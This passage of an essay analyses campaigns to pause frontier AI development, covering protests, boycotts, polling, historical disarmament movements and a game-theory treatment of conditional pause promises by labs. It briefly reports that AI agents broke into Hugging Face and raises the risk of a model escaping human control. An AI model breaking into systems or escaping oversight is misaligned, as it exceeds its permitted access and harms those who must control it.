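Stop the AI Race claims one later success. Its main request at Google DeepMind had been for chief executive Demis Hassabis to say that he would accept a conditional pause, and in January 2026 he told an audience at Davos that he was open to one. The strike may have helped, but his remark is weak evidence that the protest hurt the company, because he made it four months later and gave up nothing by doing so.

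Pull the Plug interrupts industry events. In late September 2026, four members went to a London hotel where an Nvidia executive was addressing a technology dinner. They unfurled a banner and shouted until staff pushed them out, then posted a video. Earlier that month, another member had stood on a chair at an AI conference and accused the men in charge of the technology of incompetence. That video received 153,000 likes on Instagram, and the Washington Post covered it. Both accounts come from a Guardian report that Formosa Deportiva reposted. The group had only about 300 members at the time, so the conference video reached far more people than a march by all of them could have. The interruption did almost no harm to the companies whose staff spoke at the conference, which included OpenAI and Amazon.

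Stop AI protests by blocking doors and sometimes chaining them. Its members faced charges over protests at OpenAI's headquarters in February 2025, and they hoped to use the trial to present the danger of extinction to a jury. In November 2025 an investigator handed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, a subpoena to appear while he was onstage in San Francisco. *'Regain Your Humanity'* (International Business Times UK, 2026) reported that Wynd Kaufmyn went to jail in August 2026 for locking OpenAI's doors. The Guardian described her as apparently the first anti-AI protester to be jailed.

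Each blockade had much worse consequences for the protesters than for the company. This is common in civil disobedience, which depends on other people seeing the punishment and deciding that the cause must be serious. It works badly if they decide instead that the protesters are dangerous.

### Customers, employees and legislators

The QuitGPT campaign of early 2026 urged people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions over OpenAI's political connections and its work for the Pentagon. If a million subscribers paying $20 a month left for a year, OpenAI would lose $240 million in revenue. That is many times the cost of the protests in the example above but still small for a company of its size. Users of the free version bring in little or no revenue, so the number of people who promise to quit can greatly overstate the loss.

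A boycott of one laboratory can also work against the pause campaign by funding training at another frontier laboratory. People who leave ChatGPT often still want a chatbot, and the obvious replacements come from Anthropic and Google. To slow the industry, customers would have to give up frontier models altogether, or make their return depend on a step that every company could take.

Laboratories face pressure from their employees, who are harder to replace than customers. Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, resigned in early 2026 with an open letter that said the world was in peril, though he named other crises besides AI and did not ask for a pause. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic that September and warned that superintelligence "could kill us all by the end of the decade". PauseAI had been getting about 100 new volunteers a week since the Hugging Face break-in, double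 the earlier rate. In the week of Coxon's warning it got 681, and it held protests in Paris, London and Berlin.

Those numbers suggest that an insider's resignation can recruit people much faster than a march can. The break-in and other bad news came around the same time, so not all of the recruits can be attributed to Coxon. A company also loses a resigning researcher's work, although a single departure rarely delays a model. It would lose more if many researchers left at once, or if employees carried out their pledges to stop work together.

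Legislators respond to votes, and the 70 or so British parliamentarians who asked for a superintelligence ban risked very little by signing. The government refused. Agreeing would have meant confronting the industry and possibly Washington. Campaigners who count signatures can therefore overestimate how close they are to a law. In the United States, protesters at a "Freeze AI Now" rally outside OpenAI in October 2026 appealed to Congress, according to KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026). Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, and Africanews expects them to examine the companies more closely. That could make it harder for the laboratories to refuse a pause, which a protest of 150 people cannot do, though many Democrats oppose a halt too.

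Local councils may be the easiest part of government to persuade. A council can reject one data centre without deciding anything about AI in general, and the people who object live and vote in its area. At least 21 data centres are planned in Scotland, where a rural conservation charity told the Guardian that its supporter list had grown from 400 to 4,000. Maxime Fournes, who runs PauseAI's international organisation, said that data centres had given the movement something concrete to protest about. But a developer refused one site can usually look for another, and many of the objectors care about electricity and farmland and may accept a data centre with a quieter cooling system.

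### What polls can and cannot show

Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, reported an April 2026 Change Research survey of 2,702 registered voters. A majority preferred stricter AI regulation even when the question said it might give China the lead. This matters because American politicians often cite China as the reason for not regulating AI.

The concern also crosses party lines. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers two national surveys of about 1,300 adults each, conducted in February and March and in June and July. In the summer survey, 80% of Democrats, 61% of independents and 58% of Republicans said the government had done too little. People in the same survey liked some uses of AI, with 57% expecting a positive effect on medical research and 16% a negative one.

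These questions are about regulation, and a voter who wants more of it may be thinking of fake videos or children's apps. The Future of Life Institute's finding of 64% support for its position on superintelligence is a closer measure of support for the campaigns' demand. *US public opinion of AI policy and risk*, a 2023 report by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, covered a pause itself, and estimated that 51% of Americans would support a pause on AI research and 25% would oppose it. YouGov's polls that spring, which worded the question differently, found support nearer 60%. The gap suggests how much wording matters, and both results are now more than three years old.

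It also helps to know who paid for a poll and why. *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, criticised an AI survey by Blue Rose Research because the survey's final slide revealed that its purpose was to find messages that increased support for Democrats. Pollsters with that aim can still report their results honestly, but they have a reason to choose questions that will produce strong reactions.

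Even if polls correctly show that most people want a pause, governments may not face much pressure, because people can support a pause and still vote on rents or hospital waiting times. In Luders's terms, an opinion adds to a politician's disruption cost only if voters act on it.

### Does protest work?

There is little direct evidence about AI protests. Social Change Lab, a British group that studies social movements, planned to test eight versions of a message about AI risk on about 1,600 people in the United States and another 1,600 or so in Britain. Transformer saw other research from the group, which found that autonomous weapons were the issue most likely to make the public see AI as a threat. That finding helps a campaign choose its speakers, but it doesn't show whether marches change policy.

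Economists who followed 14 American protest movements between 2017 and 2022 found that protests produced a great deal of online activity but usually had little effect on opinions or votes. The exception was the wave of Black Lives Matter protests after the killing of George Floyd. Many campaigners treat attention as a first step towards political change, but this evidence suggests that attention usually doesn't lead to it.

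A researcher who had joined several AI protests looked for past cases in which protest might have restrained a technology. He spent two to four hours on each case and estimated, as a range of percentage points, how much protest had raised the probability of the outcome. He based these ranges on his own judgement rather than a statistical model.

| Outcome | Points added by protest, in his estimate |
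|---|---|
| More ambitious British climate policies, 2019 | 40–70 |
| Cancellation of Harvard's experiment on reflecting sunlight from the stratosphere | 30–60 |
| Europe's effective moratorium on new genetically modified crops, late 1990s | 30–50 |
| President Reagan's move towards a nuclear freeze, 1980s | 20–40 |
| Germany's phase-out of nuclear power, 2011–2023 | 10–30 |
| The nuclear treaties that followed Reagan's move | 5–15 |
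| Kazakhstan giving up its nuclear weapons, early 1990s | 5–15 |
| Stricter international limits on chemicals that destroy ozone, from 1990 | 1–10 |

The cost model fits several of these estimates. Harvard could cancel a test flight with little loss, and universities tend to care about their reputation. A British government could set a climate target for 2050 and leave most of the expense to its successors. The estimates are lower for treaties and disarmament, where states had more at stake and many other factors affected the outcome. A laboratory that halted its main business would be in a position much closer to a nuclear power company's than to Harvard's.

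The numbers are limited evidence because the researcher searched for cases where restraint had happened, which leaves out the many protests that failed. One critic also argued that none of these technologies looked as important to national competitiveness as AI does. The researcher thought that too strong and pointed to two industries that money alone did not protect. Nuclear power companies in Germany stood to make about €73 billion from longer plant lifetimes and still lost, and American biotechnology companies spent more than $140 million on lobbying between 1998 and 2003. But Germany could buy electricity elsewhere, while many American officials believe that nothing can replace a lead in AI.

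He thought AI protests could plausibly raise awareness but doubted that they would achieve a pause, because few powerful politicians supported one. Since then, Sanders, Casar and dozens of British parliamentarians have backed bans or pauses, which weakens that reason for doubt. He also concluded that groups benefit from organising before a shocking event. The events of 2026 fit that conclusion, because PauseAI already had chapters for new volunteers to join when the news about Hugging Face broke.

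### Attention and backlash

Campaigners disagree about whether to break rules. In 2024, PauseAI's leaders ruled out sit-ins in remarks to Wired, quoted in Slashdot's *How Do You Protest AI Development?* One of them wanted the group to be a moderate base for others. Fournes still opposes direct action. He told the Guardian that it was "extremely counterproductive", would trigger "an immune response" from society, and could be used by laboratories to dismiss the whole movement as criminal.

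Emma, a bartender who joined Pull the Plug after the Hugging Face break-in, made the opposite case. She wanted to show people that they had the power to make executives uncomfortable. Her group can point to its 153,000 likes, more than a polite leaflet would have got. Disruption by one group can also help another that distances itself from it. After Just Stop Oil blocked the motorway around London in November 2022, Markus Ostarek and colleagues found that people who became more aware of the group also became more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental organisation. PauseAI could benefit in the same way if the public can tell it apart from Stop AI.

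Two campaign groups faced questions after someone threw a petrol bomb at the house of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in April 2026, Fortune (2026) reported. Five months earlier, OpenAI had told staff to shelter in place because of concerns about a co-founder of Stop AI. The writer Nirit Weiss-Blatt told Fortune that apocalyptic language could radicalise anxious young followers even if nobody called for violence. But Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism, said it was too easy to confuse violent groups with people who want regulation or a pause.

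Weiss-Blatt's criticism applies to PauseAI's message as well as to Stop AI's tactics, so PauseAI can't avoid it just by not blocking roads. It also can't easily drop the message, because extinction is its main reason for asking for a pause. It can, however, keep its own protests lawful and condemn violence quickly. The effect of a blockade on lawmakers probably depends on whether they were already sympathetic. Those who already want a pause may welcome the publicity, but a cautious legislator who supports a pause after a blockade risks looking as if he gave in to it. This makes it harder for the legislators the campaigns still need to win over to support a pause.

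## Why sustained campaigns lose coherence

Governments could take years to negotiate a treaty on AI, so a campaign for one has to stay coherent for years, with one agreed demand, one strategy, and an organisation that can act on them. Three earlier American movements to halt something dangerous drew huge support. But the Nuclear Weapons Freeze Campaign lost control of its demand to politicians, the Moratorium to End the War in Vietnam closed within a year of its launch, and the movement against nuclear tests shrank after it won part of what it wanted.

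### The Nuclear Weapons Freeze Campaign

In the late 1970s, American peace groups were asking for different halts. The American Friends Service Committee, a Quaker organisation, wanted the United States to freeze its nuclear weapons unilaterally. Mobilization for Survival, a coalition, wanted a three-year moratorium that also covered nuclear power. In December 1979 Randall Forsberg, a young defence researcher, told the coalition's annual meeting that most Americans would agree with them if they asked both superpowers to stop.

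In her April 1980 "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race", Forsberg asked the United States and the Soviet Union for an "immediate, mutual freeze" on testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, and on new missiles and aircraft designed mainly to carry them. Santese (2023) explains in *The SDI* that Forsberg wanted a proposal moderate enough for middle-class voters and thought each side could verify it with the means it already had.

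According to Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*, Forsberg and the activist George Sommaripa also wrote a plan for 1980 to 1984. The campaign would first win over peace organisations, then large interest groups, then the general public, and only then take the issue into elections. They warned that entering national politics too early would do more harm than good.

Supporters moved faster than the leaders had planned almost immediately. To the leaders' dismay, enthusiasts in western Massachusetts put a freeze proposal on the ballot in November 1980. It won in 59 of the 62 towns that voted, including most of those that Ronald Reagan carried the same day. Once in office, Reagan began a large nuclear build-up, and some of his officials talked about winning a nuclear war, which frightened many more people into joining. On 12 June 1982, nearly a million people marched in New York. By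 that November, voters had approved a freeze in nine of the ten states that held a referendum on it. The total across all the ballots was 11.6 million votes in favour and 7.9 million against.

By then members of Congress had introduced their own freeze resolutions, at least two years earlier than the plan intended. Forsberg had asked for an immediate freeze, but the joint resolution of March 1982 asked the two governments to "decide when and how" to achieve one. The House of Representatives rejected a freeze resolution that August by 204 votes to 202. In May 1983 it passed one by 278 to 149, but members had added qualifications that lengthened the text from 16 lines to 152, according to Cortright (2024), in *Peace Movements and Policy*. Representative Leon Panetta told his colleagues that hawks and doves alike could read anything they wanted into it. The resolution was not binding, and the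 Senate rejected its version that November. A week after the House vote, Congress authorised money for the MX, a new missile with ten warheads.

In May 1982 Reagan proposed talks on reducing strategic weapons, and in March 1983, a week after the House began its second freeze debate, he announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a research programme for a missile shield. Maar's *A Force to be Reckoned With* describes White House memos about how to take over the movement's support. One aide argued that the administration would win the propaganda battle if it adopted the word "freeze" itself. Missile defence was well suited to winning over the movement's supporters because it promised to end their fear of nuclear war. Campaign leaders told people about it in fact sheets, but they found that few would march against a research project, and they organised no public events about it.

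In 1984 the Democrats put the freeze in their platform, and the campaign's political committee sent thousands of volunteers to help the party's candidate, Walter Mondale. Reagan, who now spoke about peace and arms control, won 49 states. Support for the freeze had averaged 72% in polls in 1983, much the same as the year before, but many of those supporters evidently trusted Reagan to prevent a war or cared more about something else. Press coverage fell, and in 1987 the campaign merged with SANE, an older disarmament group, to form what is now Peace Action.

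Maar blames the nuclear freeze campaign's decline partly on missile defence and partly on its alliance with politicians, who could endorse a freeze and then vote for the MX missile a week later. He writes that the movement lost its message by trying to appeal to everyone. He doesn't call it a failure, though, because he thinks the pressure made an administration that disliked arms control reconsider.

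Wittner counts the campaign as a success. A month after the freeze resolution reached Congress, Reagan began saying that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". In the autumn of 1983 he told his secretary of state that he might propose abolishing all nuclear weapons. Cortright, who took part in the movement, adds that Mikhail Gorbachev cannot have caused this change of tone, because it came before he took power in Moscow in 1985. Cortright also credits the activists with cutting the MX programme from 200 missiles to 50, and with years of lobbying that led Congress to suspend nuclear tests in 1992. David Meyer, a sociologist who wrote his doctoral thesis on the Freeze, concludes in *Froze and reversed the arms race* (Politics Outdoors) that the result was both less and more than most activists had imagined.

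There is strong evidence that the Freeze changed what Reagan said, but weaker evidence that it produced the later treaties, because the talks stayed largely deadlocked until Gorbachev came to power and some historians credit Reagan's own dislike of nuclear weapons. Maar's and Wittner's accounts are compatible on most points, since a campaign can fail to win its demand and still make a government more cautious.

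A similar result would be less reassuring for a campaign to pause AI. The superpowers could dismantle missiles they had built while the campaigners were losing votes in Congress. People who fear superintelligence believe nobody could reliably recall it once it existed, so a good agreement seven years after the first demand might come too late.

### The Moratorium to End the War in Vietnam

In the spring of 1969 Jerome Grossman, a Massachusetts businessman, proposed a national strike if the Vietnam War was still going on that October. Sam Brown, who had organised students for an anti-war presidential candidate the year before, thought the word "strike" would put off moderates, so he and a few friends called it a moratorium. People would stop their usual business and attend vigils, lectures or church services near home. The protest would last one day in October and grow by a day each month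 until the government committed to leaving Vietnam.

The first day, 15 October, drew about two million people across the country by common estimates, including some 100,000 on Boston Common. Many had never protested before, and taking part was easy because the events were local and took only a few hours.

President Nixon replied on television on 3 November. He asked the "silent majority" of Americans for support and described a plan to bring troops home gradually while South Vietnam took over the fighting. His approval rating rose to about two-thirds. The Moratorium's second round coincided with a more radical coalition's march on Washington, which drew at least a quarter of a million people and most of the attention. The Moratorium's three days of protests in December were small. Nixon kept announcing withdrawals, so supporters who mainly wanted American soldiers home could believe they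 were getting what they wanted.

The organisers would have failed to keep to their schedule even without Nixon's speech. By September 1970 the plan required twelve days of protest a month, and anyone who had attended from the start would have given up 78 days in a year. Few people with jobs can do that. But once the organisers had promised a longer protest every month, one of the same length looked like a retreat.

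In April 1970 the Moratorium committee, which was in debt, announced that it would disband, and its leaders said that mass demonstrations had run their course as a tactic. Less than two weeks later Nixon sent troops into Cambodia. The biggest student protests of the war began as the committee's national office was closing. Students went on strike at hundreds of colleges, especially after National Guardsmen killed four people at Kent State University in Ohio.

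The October 1969 protests may have helped prevent a major escalation of the war. Nixon had secretly threatened North Vietnam with one if it made no concessions by 1 November, and he wrote in his memoirs that the protests had undermined the threat. Historians disagree about how much the protests influenced his decision not to carry it out. The committee didn't know about the threat, so it couldn't use this possible success to keep its volunteers or pay its debts.

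### The movement against nuclear tests

SANE, the group that later merged with the Freeze, began in 1957 as the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy. It called for an end to nuclear tests as a first step towards disarmament, and chose tests because people could picture their victims. Explosions in the atmosphere spread radioactive strontium, which got into grass, then into milk and then into children's bones. SANE published newspaper advertisements signed by scientists and doctors, and local committees spread quickly. On 1 November 1961 a new group, Women Strike for Peace, brought out about 50,000 women in some 60 cities, by its own count.

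The movement had already damaged itself once. In 1960, after a Senate inquiry looked for communists in SANE, its board barred them to protect the group's reputation with moderates. SANE lost some of its most committed members as several New York chapters left, along with well-known supporters such as the chemist Linus Pauling.

The turning point was the partial test ban of 1963, which stopped American, Soviet and British tests in the atmosphere but allowed them underground. Roughly two-thirds of all American nuclear tests took place after it, and the weapons kept improving. But because milk became safer, parents who had joined over fallout no longer had an urgent reason to attend meetings. Paul Boyer's essay *From Activism to Apathy* (1984) gives several other reasons for the public's loss of interest, including the Vietnam War, which took up activists' time. SANE began opposing that war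 too, and its membership fell. It survived as a small organisation, and its office and mailing list were useful when nuclear fear returned under Reagan.

The ban was a success for public health. It also shows the risk of recruiting people through the most visible harm when a campaign has a broader aim, because the government can remove that harm and leave the others in place.

### Who can rewrite the AI demand

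The Freeze lost its demand even though Forsberg had written it clearly, so precise wording is not enough to protect a campaign. The Sanders-Casar bill is also precise, but if it moved through Congress, members would propose amendments, and its supporters would have to decide whether a pause with a higher threshold or a national security waiver was still worth having. They would find it easier to refuse a bad amendment if they had agreed beforehand which changes would make them withdraw their support. The campaigns have not published a joint list of such changes.

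PauseAI's leaders have thought about the problem. In the discussion below da Rui and Fournes's account of the group, one reader passed on a worry that companies would capture a popular movement and use it to win rules that entrenched them. Another replied that any attempt at regulation runs that risk, and that this is a reason to be careful rather than to do nothing. Da Rui answered that the demand should be "tamper-evident", with strong drafting by allied policy groups, which might help the public notice a change. But PauseAI leaves most of the drafting to others, and a protest group that doesn't write the text will have trouble defending it line by line, as Freeze activists discovered in 1983.

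The campaigns already face rival offers. The White House accord of September 2026 offers worried voters auditors and board committees instead of a halt. The accord is a weaker rival than missile defence was, because Trump calls the danger a hoax, while Reagan said he shared the protesters' fear. Amodei's proposals are more like Reagan's. He accepts that AI could be catastrophic and proposes regulation short of a halt, which may well be enough for a frightened voter. Laboratories can also promise that research will make the next system safe, and, as with missile defence, protesters can't easily oppose research that hasn't failed yet.

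A campaign could find partial success even harder to survive. PauseAI's recruitment rose after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. If the laboratories learned to contain their agents, such incidents would become rare and training would continue, much as nuclear testing continued underground after the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty. Better containment would be an improvement, and some volunteers would reasonably conclude that the problem was being solved. PauseAI would then have to persuade them that a more capable model might still escape human control.

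### The break over direct action

Stop AI began as a breakaway from PauseAI. Some of its founders had joined PauseAI protests and wanted to block doors, which PauseAI did not allow. Two groups with different tactics need not weaken each other. Da Rui and Fournes use the activist Bill Moyer's scheme, in which a lasting movement needs ordinary citizens, organisers, reformers inside institutions and rebels. They see PauseAI as the organiser and accept that somebody else may usefully play the rebel, but they refuse to ally with anyone they expect to encourage violence or use tactics that would damage PauseAI's longer-term aims.

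The Freeze movement kept the two roles closer together. In 1986 activists set up a separate group, the American Peace Test, to organise mass trespass at the nuclear test site in Nevada. Police arrested more than 13,000 people there between 1985 and 1988, including the Freeze Campaign's director, Jane Gruenebaum. Activists also took Mike Kopetski, a congressional candidate from Oregon, to see the protests. Cortright reports that Kopetski left convinced that the tests had to stop. He won a seat in 1990 and led the House effort for the testing moratorium. So civil disobedience can win a legislator's support as well as lose it. But the test site was in a remote desert, so the protests disturbed far fewer members of the public than blocking a street or office does.

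Stop AI shows how a small group that depends on disruption can split. Guido Reichstadter, a co-founder, had left the group before he began his hunger strike in September 2025. That November the group broke with another co-founder after, it said, he renounced non-violence. When a blockade no longer attracts reporters, its organisers can either repeat it for less attention or do something more drastic, and members who have already risked jail may disagree sharply about which to choose.

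Sensibly, none of the AI groups has promised that its protests will grow every month. But Joseph Miller of PauseAI UK came close when he told Transformer that the London march of February 2026 would look "tiny compared to what comes next". The November march was larger by some counts, but if next year's is smaller, journalists can use his remark against him.

Outsiders rarely notice that PauseAI US is a separate organisation from PauseAI, with its own leaders and approach. Below the same post, a critic accused PauseAI US's director of repeated personal attacks on people who work with AI companies or attend events with them, and said that supporters would judge both organisations together as long as they shared a name. PauseAI US's head of fundraising defended telling people that it is wrong to join an AI company. A potential donor who had read the director's posts thought that having someone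 in her role probably did more good than harm. Both organisations want a pause, but the dispute affects whom they can work with, and it came up while PauseAI was asking the same readers for money.

### Money and volunteers

PauseAI spent less than $600,000 between its start in 2023 and June 2026. That month, da Rui and Fournes warned that its money would run out in October. They said $300,000 a year would keep the executive team and two conferences going. About $1 million would pay for more regional organisers and a fundraiser, so that the group would never again be "one grant away from closing". With $3.5 million, it could also run paid advertising.

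Even the survival budget is more than the roughly $200,000 a year that PauseAI had spent on average, because the group reorganised to become more coherent. Until December 2025, a leadership team of around twenty people made decisions in meetings that different members attended each time, and much of the discussion was spread across a sprawling chat server. A small paid team now runs the organisation. It can decide faster and keep records, but it needs salaries every month, whereas volunteers could stop working for a while and come back.

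PauseAI's British branch was still organising marches in November, so the movement outlived the October deadline, at least in Britain. That is little evidence of how much money the international organisation has, because national groups can raise their own. PauseAI France already employs its own staff and has more than a hundred paying members. A few hundred paying members in every country would contribute less than one large donor, but they would be unlikely to leave all at once.

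New volunteers alone do not solve the problem. In June about 200 people a month were applying, and the leaders said that newcomers were already arriving faster than the organisation as a whole could take them in. The week of Jacob Coxon's warning in September brought more than three months' worth of applicants. Somebody has to answer each of them, find them a local group and give them something to do. One Australian volunteer spent about six hours on a first email to a politician, got a meeting with an assistant who said that AI wasn't the politician's responsibility, and left confused and demoralised. The Australian branch now provides sample emails and sends an experienced member along to first meetings. Without such help, many of September's recruits will probably drift away before the next shock.

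More money could also weaken a movement if most of it went to advertising. The California freeze campaign of 1982 spent about $2 million on advertisements, with film stars who worked for free, and won by 52% to 48%. Some activists disliked this approach. One said the campaign had failed to build networks that could produce a hundred letters at short notice. Organisers outside Los Angeles also resented decisions made there by Harold Willens, a wealthy backer. PauseAI plans to spend on organisers first and on advertising only at the highest funding level, which suggests its leaders see the risk.

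PauseAI licenses its name to national groups, and can revoke the licence, to keep its message steady as it grows. The groups must accept a common mission, a code of conduct and shared public positions, but they choose most of their own activities. SANE's experience in 1960 suggests that the central office should rarely revoke a licence, because the chapter can leave and take its members with it.

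### Allies with different reasons, and the data-centre moratorium

The London march of February 2026 brought together people who fear extinction and people who object to what AI is doing now. A group of picture-book authors and illustrators called AI "the thief of everything" on their flag. A musician named Andy told Transformer he wanted licences for legitimate uses of AI and no others. One invited speaker, an academic who had won a court case against Apple, talked mostly about corporate power. Frieda Lurken of Pull the Plug argued the two sides don't have to compete.

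People worried about present harms and people worried about extinction can march together without agreeing on much, but a shared demand is harder. Da Rui and Fournes say that people who had come because of present harms arrived at the pause "of their own accord" during the discussions that followed the march. This is weak evidence, since it is the organisers' own account of a self-selected audience. A founding director of PauseAI Australia estimated that about half of the people who join are much less interested in extinction than in other risks or grievances. His group accepts them and keeps its message to politicians and journalists focused on extinction. That works while those members accept it, but a chapter where they are the majority may eventually want a different message.

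PauseAI's list of safeguards includes avoiding general anti-AI sentiment, so that nobody mistakes it for an enemy of technology. Yet its leaders evidently decided that a movement that avoided it entirely would be too small. PauseAI organised its biggest march with groups that draw on that sentiment, and one of its 2026 campaigns used the fear of losing jobs to start conversations about catastrophe. In France, that campaign attracted six partner organisations and led to simultaneous demonstrations in three cities.

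The most serious competing demand is for a moratorium on new data centres. In December 2025 more than 230 environmental groups asked Congress for a national moratorium. Senator Sanders called for one the same month, nine months before he introduced his bill to ban superintelligence. People at the London march often mentioned data centres and their water use. Global Action Plan, an environmental charity that supported the march, coordinated several demonstrations against data centres around Britain the same weekend.

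A moratorium on new data centres appeals to pause campaigners because data centres give protesters something concrete to oppose, and training larger models will eventually require more of them. A long national moratorium in the United States would slow the growth of its laboratories, but they could still train models in the data centres they already have. For example, 10,000 H100 chips could complete a run at the Sanders-Casar threshold in a month. With their cooling and other equipment, they would draw perhaps 14 megawatts, which many existing data centres can supply. Companies could also build abroad, where foreign inspectors might find it harder to check what the chips were being used for.

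The larger danger for the pause campaigns is that developers can settle with the residents, for example by paying for new power lines or promising the town tax revenue. Someone who joined because of an electricity bill may then be satisfied and stop campaigning, as many parents did in 1963. To keep these supporters, pause campaigners have to explain the risk of extinction before the company makes its offer. But talk of extinction will put off some residents, and a campaigner who needs their votes at the next council meeting may prefer not to raise it.

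## Promises to stop if others stop

Suppose that two equally capable laboratories must each choose to pause or keep racing. If both race, each gets a payoff of 2. If both pause, each gets 3, because the danger falls and neither loses ground. A laboratory that pauses while its rival races gets 0, because it loses its customers and the danger remains. These numbers are invented, and the result depends on a fourth, the payoff for racing while the other laboratory pauses.

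In the first table that payoff is 4. Each cell gives A's payoff and then B's.

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If laboratory B pauses, laboratory A gets a payoff of 3 by pausing and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by pausing and 2 by racing. B faces the same payoffs, so each does better by racing whatever the other does, and both end up with 2 when they would have got 3 if both had paused. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the term to AI companies. A promise to pause does not help unless somebody enforces it, because each laboratory gains by breaking it.

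In the second table racing alone pays only 2.5, perhaps because the winner fears losing control of what it builds.

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 3, 3 | 0, 2.5 |
| A races | 2.5, 0 | 2, 2 |

Now A wants to pause if B pauses and to race if B races. Game theorists call this an assurance game, because each side will stop once it is sure enough of the other. To find out how sure, let *p* be the probability, in A's estimation, that B will pause. A can expect

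pausing: 3*p* + 0(1 − *p*) = 3*p*

racing: 2.5*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + 0.5*p*

Pausing is better when 3*p* > 2 + 0.5*p*, which means 2.5*p* > 2, or *p* > 0.8. A laboratory that is 75% sure its rival will pause will keep training, even though both laboratories would prefer a joint pause. The same calculation for the first table gives *p* > 2, which is impossible for a probability, so pausing is never better there.

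More rivals make this harder. If a single racing company can spoil the pause, A must be 80% sure that all of them will stop. With five rivals that decide independently, A has to be about 96% sure of each.

Penalties can turn the first game into the second. If a laboratory that races while its rival keeps a promise loses 1.5, its payoff falls from 4 to 2.5. A penalty below 1 would leave cheating profitable. Quick detection also helps, because a conditional promise lets A resume work once it learns that B is cheating. Suppose A finds out after a tenth of the planned pause. A gets 0 for that tenth and 2 for the rest, an average of 1.8, while B gets 4 and then 2, an average of 2.2. B would have done better by pausing, and A now needs to be only 20% sure that B will pause to make pausing worthwhile. This assumes that B's head start stops mattering once A resumes, which may be false if AI systems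 are speeding up their own development.

### What the chief executives have promised

Stop the AI Race wants every chief executive to promise to pause if all the others do. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said at Davos in January 2026 that he was open to such a pause. According to the group, as quoted by SFist, Dario Amodei of Anthropic said there that he would "figure something out" if he and Hassabis were the only two in the race. But OpenAI, xAI, Meta and several Chinese companies also train advanced models. Neither man gave a date, defined a pause or explained how he would know that the others had stopped.

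If every chief executive made the promise in the group's words, they could all keep training without breaking it, because each would be waiting for the others to stop. A common starting date would solve that problem, but it would not make the promise more believable. In both tables, a laboratory that secretly intends to race still gains if its rival pauses, so it has a reason to make the same promise as an honest laboratory. The game theorist Robert Aumann made this point about assurance games in 1990. Public promises still have some use. A company that broke one would have to explain itself to its employees, and a chief executive who refused to make even a conditional promise would reveal something about his intentions to his rivals.

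Anthropic went further in a June 2026 essay about AI that builds its own successors. It wrote that if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably stopped, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause". Felstead's *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026) lists the conditions Anthropic attached. Well-resourced laboratories in several countries would have to stop under the same terms, be able to check on one another, and agree in advance what starts the pause, what ends it and who judges. Within days, OpenAI called for an international organisation that could slow frontier development when needed, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*. Anthropic's list fairly describes what assurance would require, but the company was willing to stop only after somebody had put those arrangements in place.

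### The promise Anthropic dropped

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, committed the company to pause if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards, whatever its rivals did. A new version, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Under it, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

Anthropic's reason was that if a careful developer stops while others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace. It made the same argument in June, warning that a slowdown that let the least careful developers catch up "could leave everyone less safe". The argument holds in the first table, where a laboratory that stops alone gets 0 and its rival gets 4. The old promise was worth more in the second table, because a rival who believed that Anthropic would stop would have wanted to stop too. Withdrawing the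 promise therefore removed a reason for others to pause.

Stop the AI Race complained that Anthropic had "quietly dropped" its commitment. The complaint is sound except for the word "quietly", since the company published the new policy and the press reported it. Anthropic is now most likely to pause when it is well ahead and has least to lose by pausing. In a close race, when the temptation to cut corners is strongest, the policy gives the public little protection.

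Amodei still promises to stop if he comes to believe that AI cannot be built safely. TheZvi objected in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei had not explained how he would find this out. Nobody outside Anthropic can say what evidence would oblige him to stop.

Anthropic has also slowed down without waiting for rivals to do the same. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) reproduced a post by Amodei announcing that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (making the model reliably do what its developers intend). A delay is better evidence of willingness to slow down than a promise because it costs money, but this one gave rivals no particular reason to delay as well.

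### "Pacing the Frontier"

The employees who signed the July 2026 letter asked Washington to support work on tools for a joint slowdown. They wrote that companies and countries were under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause", only the option of one (*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026).

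The letter opened on 28 July with 1,134 signatures, 267 of them anonymous in a copy of the list saved that day (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). Willison counted 1,324 by early August. TheZvi quotes a tally in which 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, against 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and DeepMind, and notes that xAI was conspicuously missing (*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*). In the assurance game, a laboratory has to worry most about the rival it trusts least, so a modest turnout at xAI would reassure OpenAI more than a large one at Anthropic does.

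Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, and Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* quotes an objection from Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive: "It is their company. They could just stop." He is right that nobody forces the companies to train, but the signatories had already conceded that a company that stops alone loses, and most of them are employees who cannot stop a training run. His objection applies more strongly to the chief executives, who could do a good deal by themselves, such as publishing the exact terms on which they would pause or letting outsiders observe.

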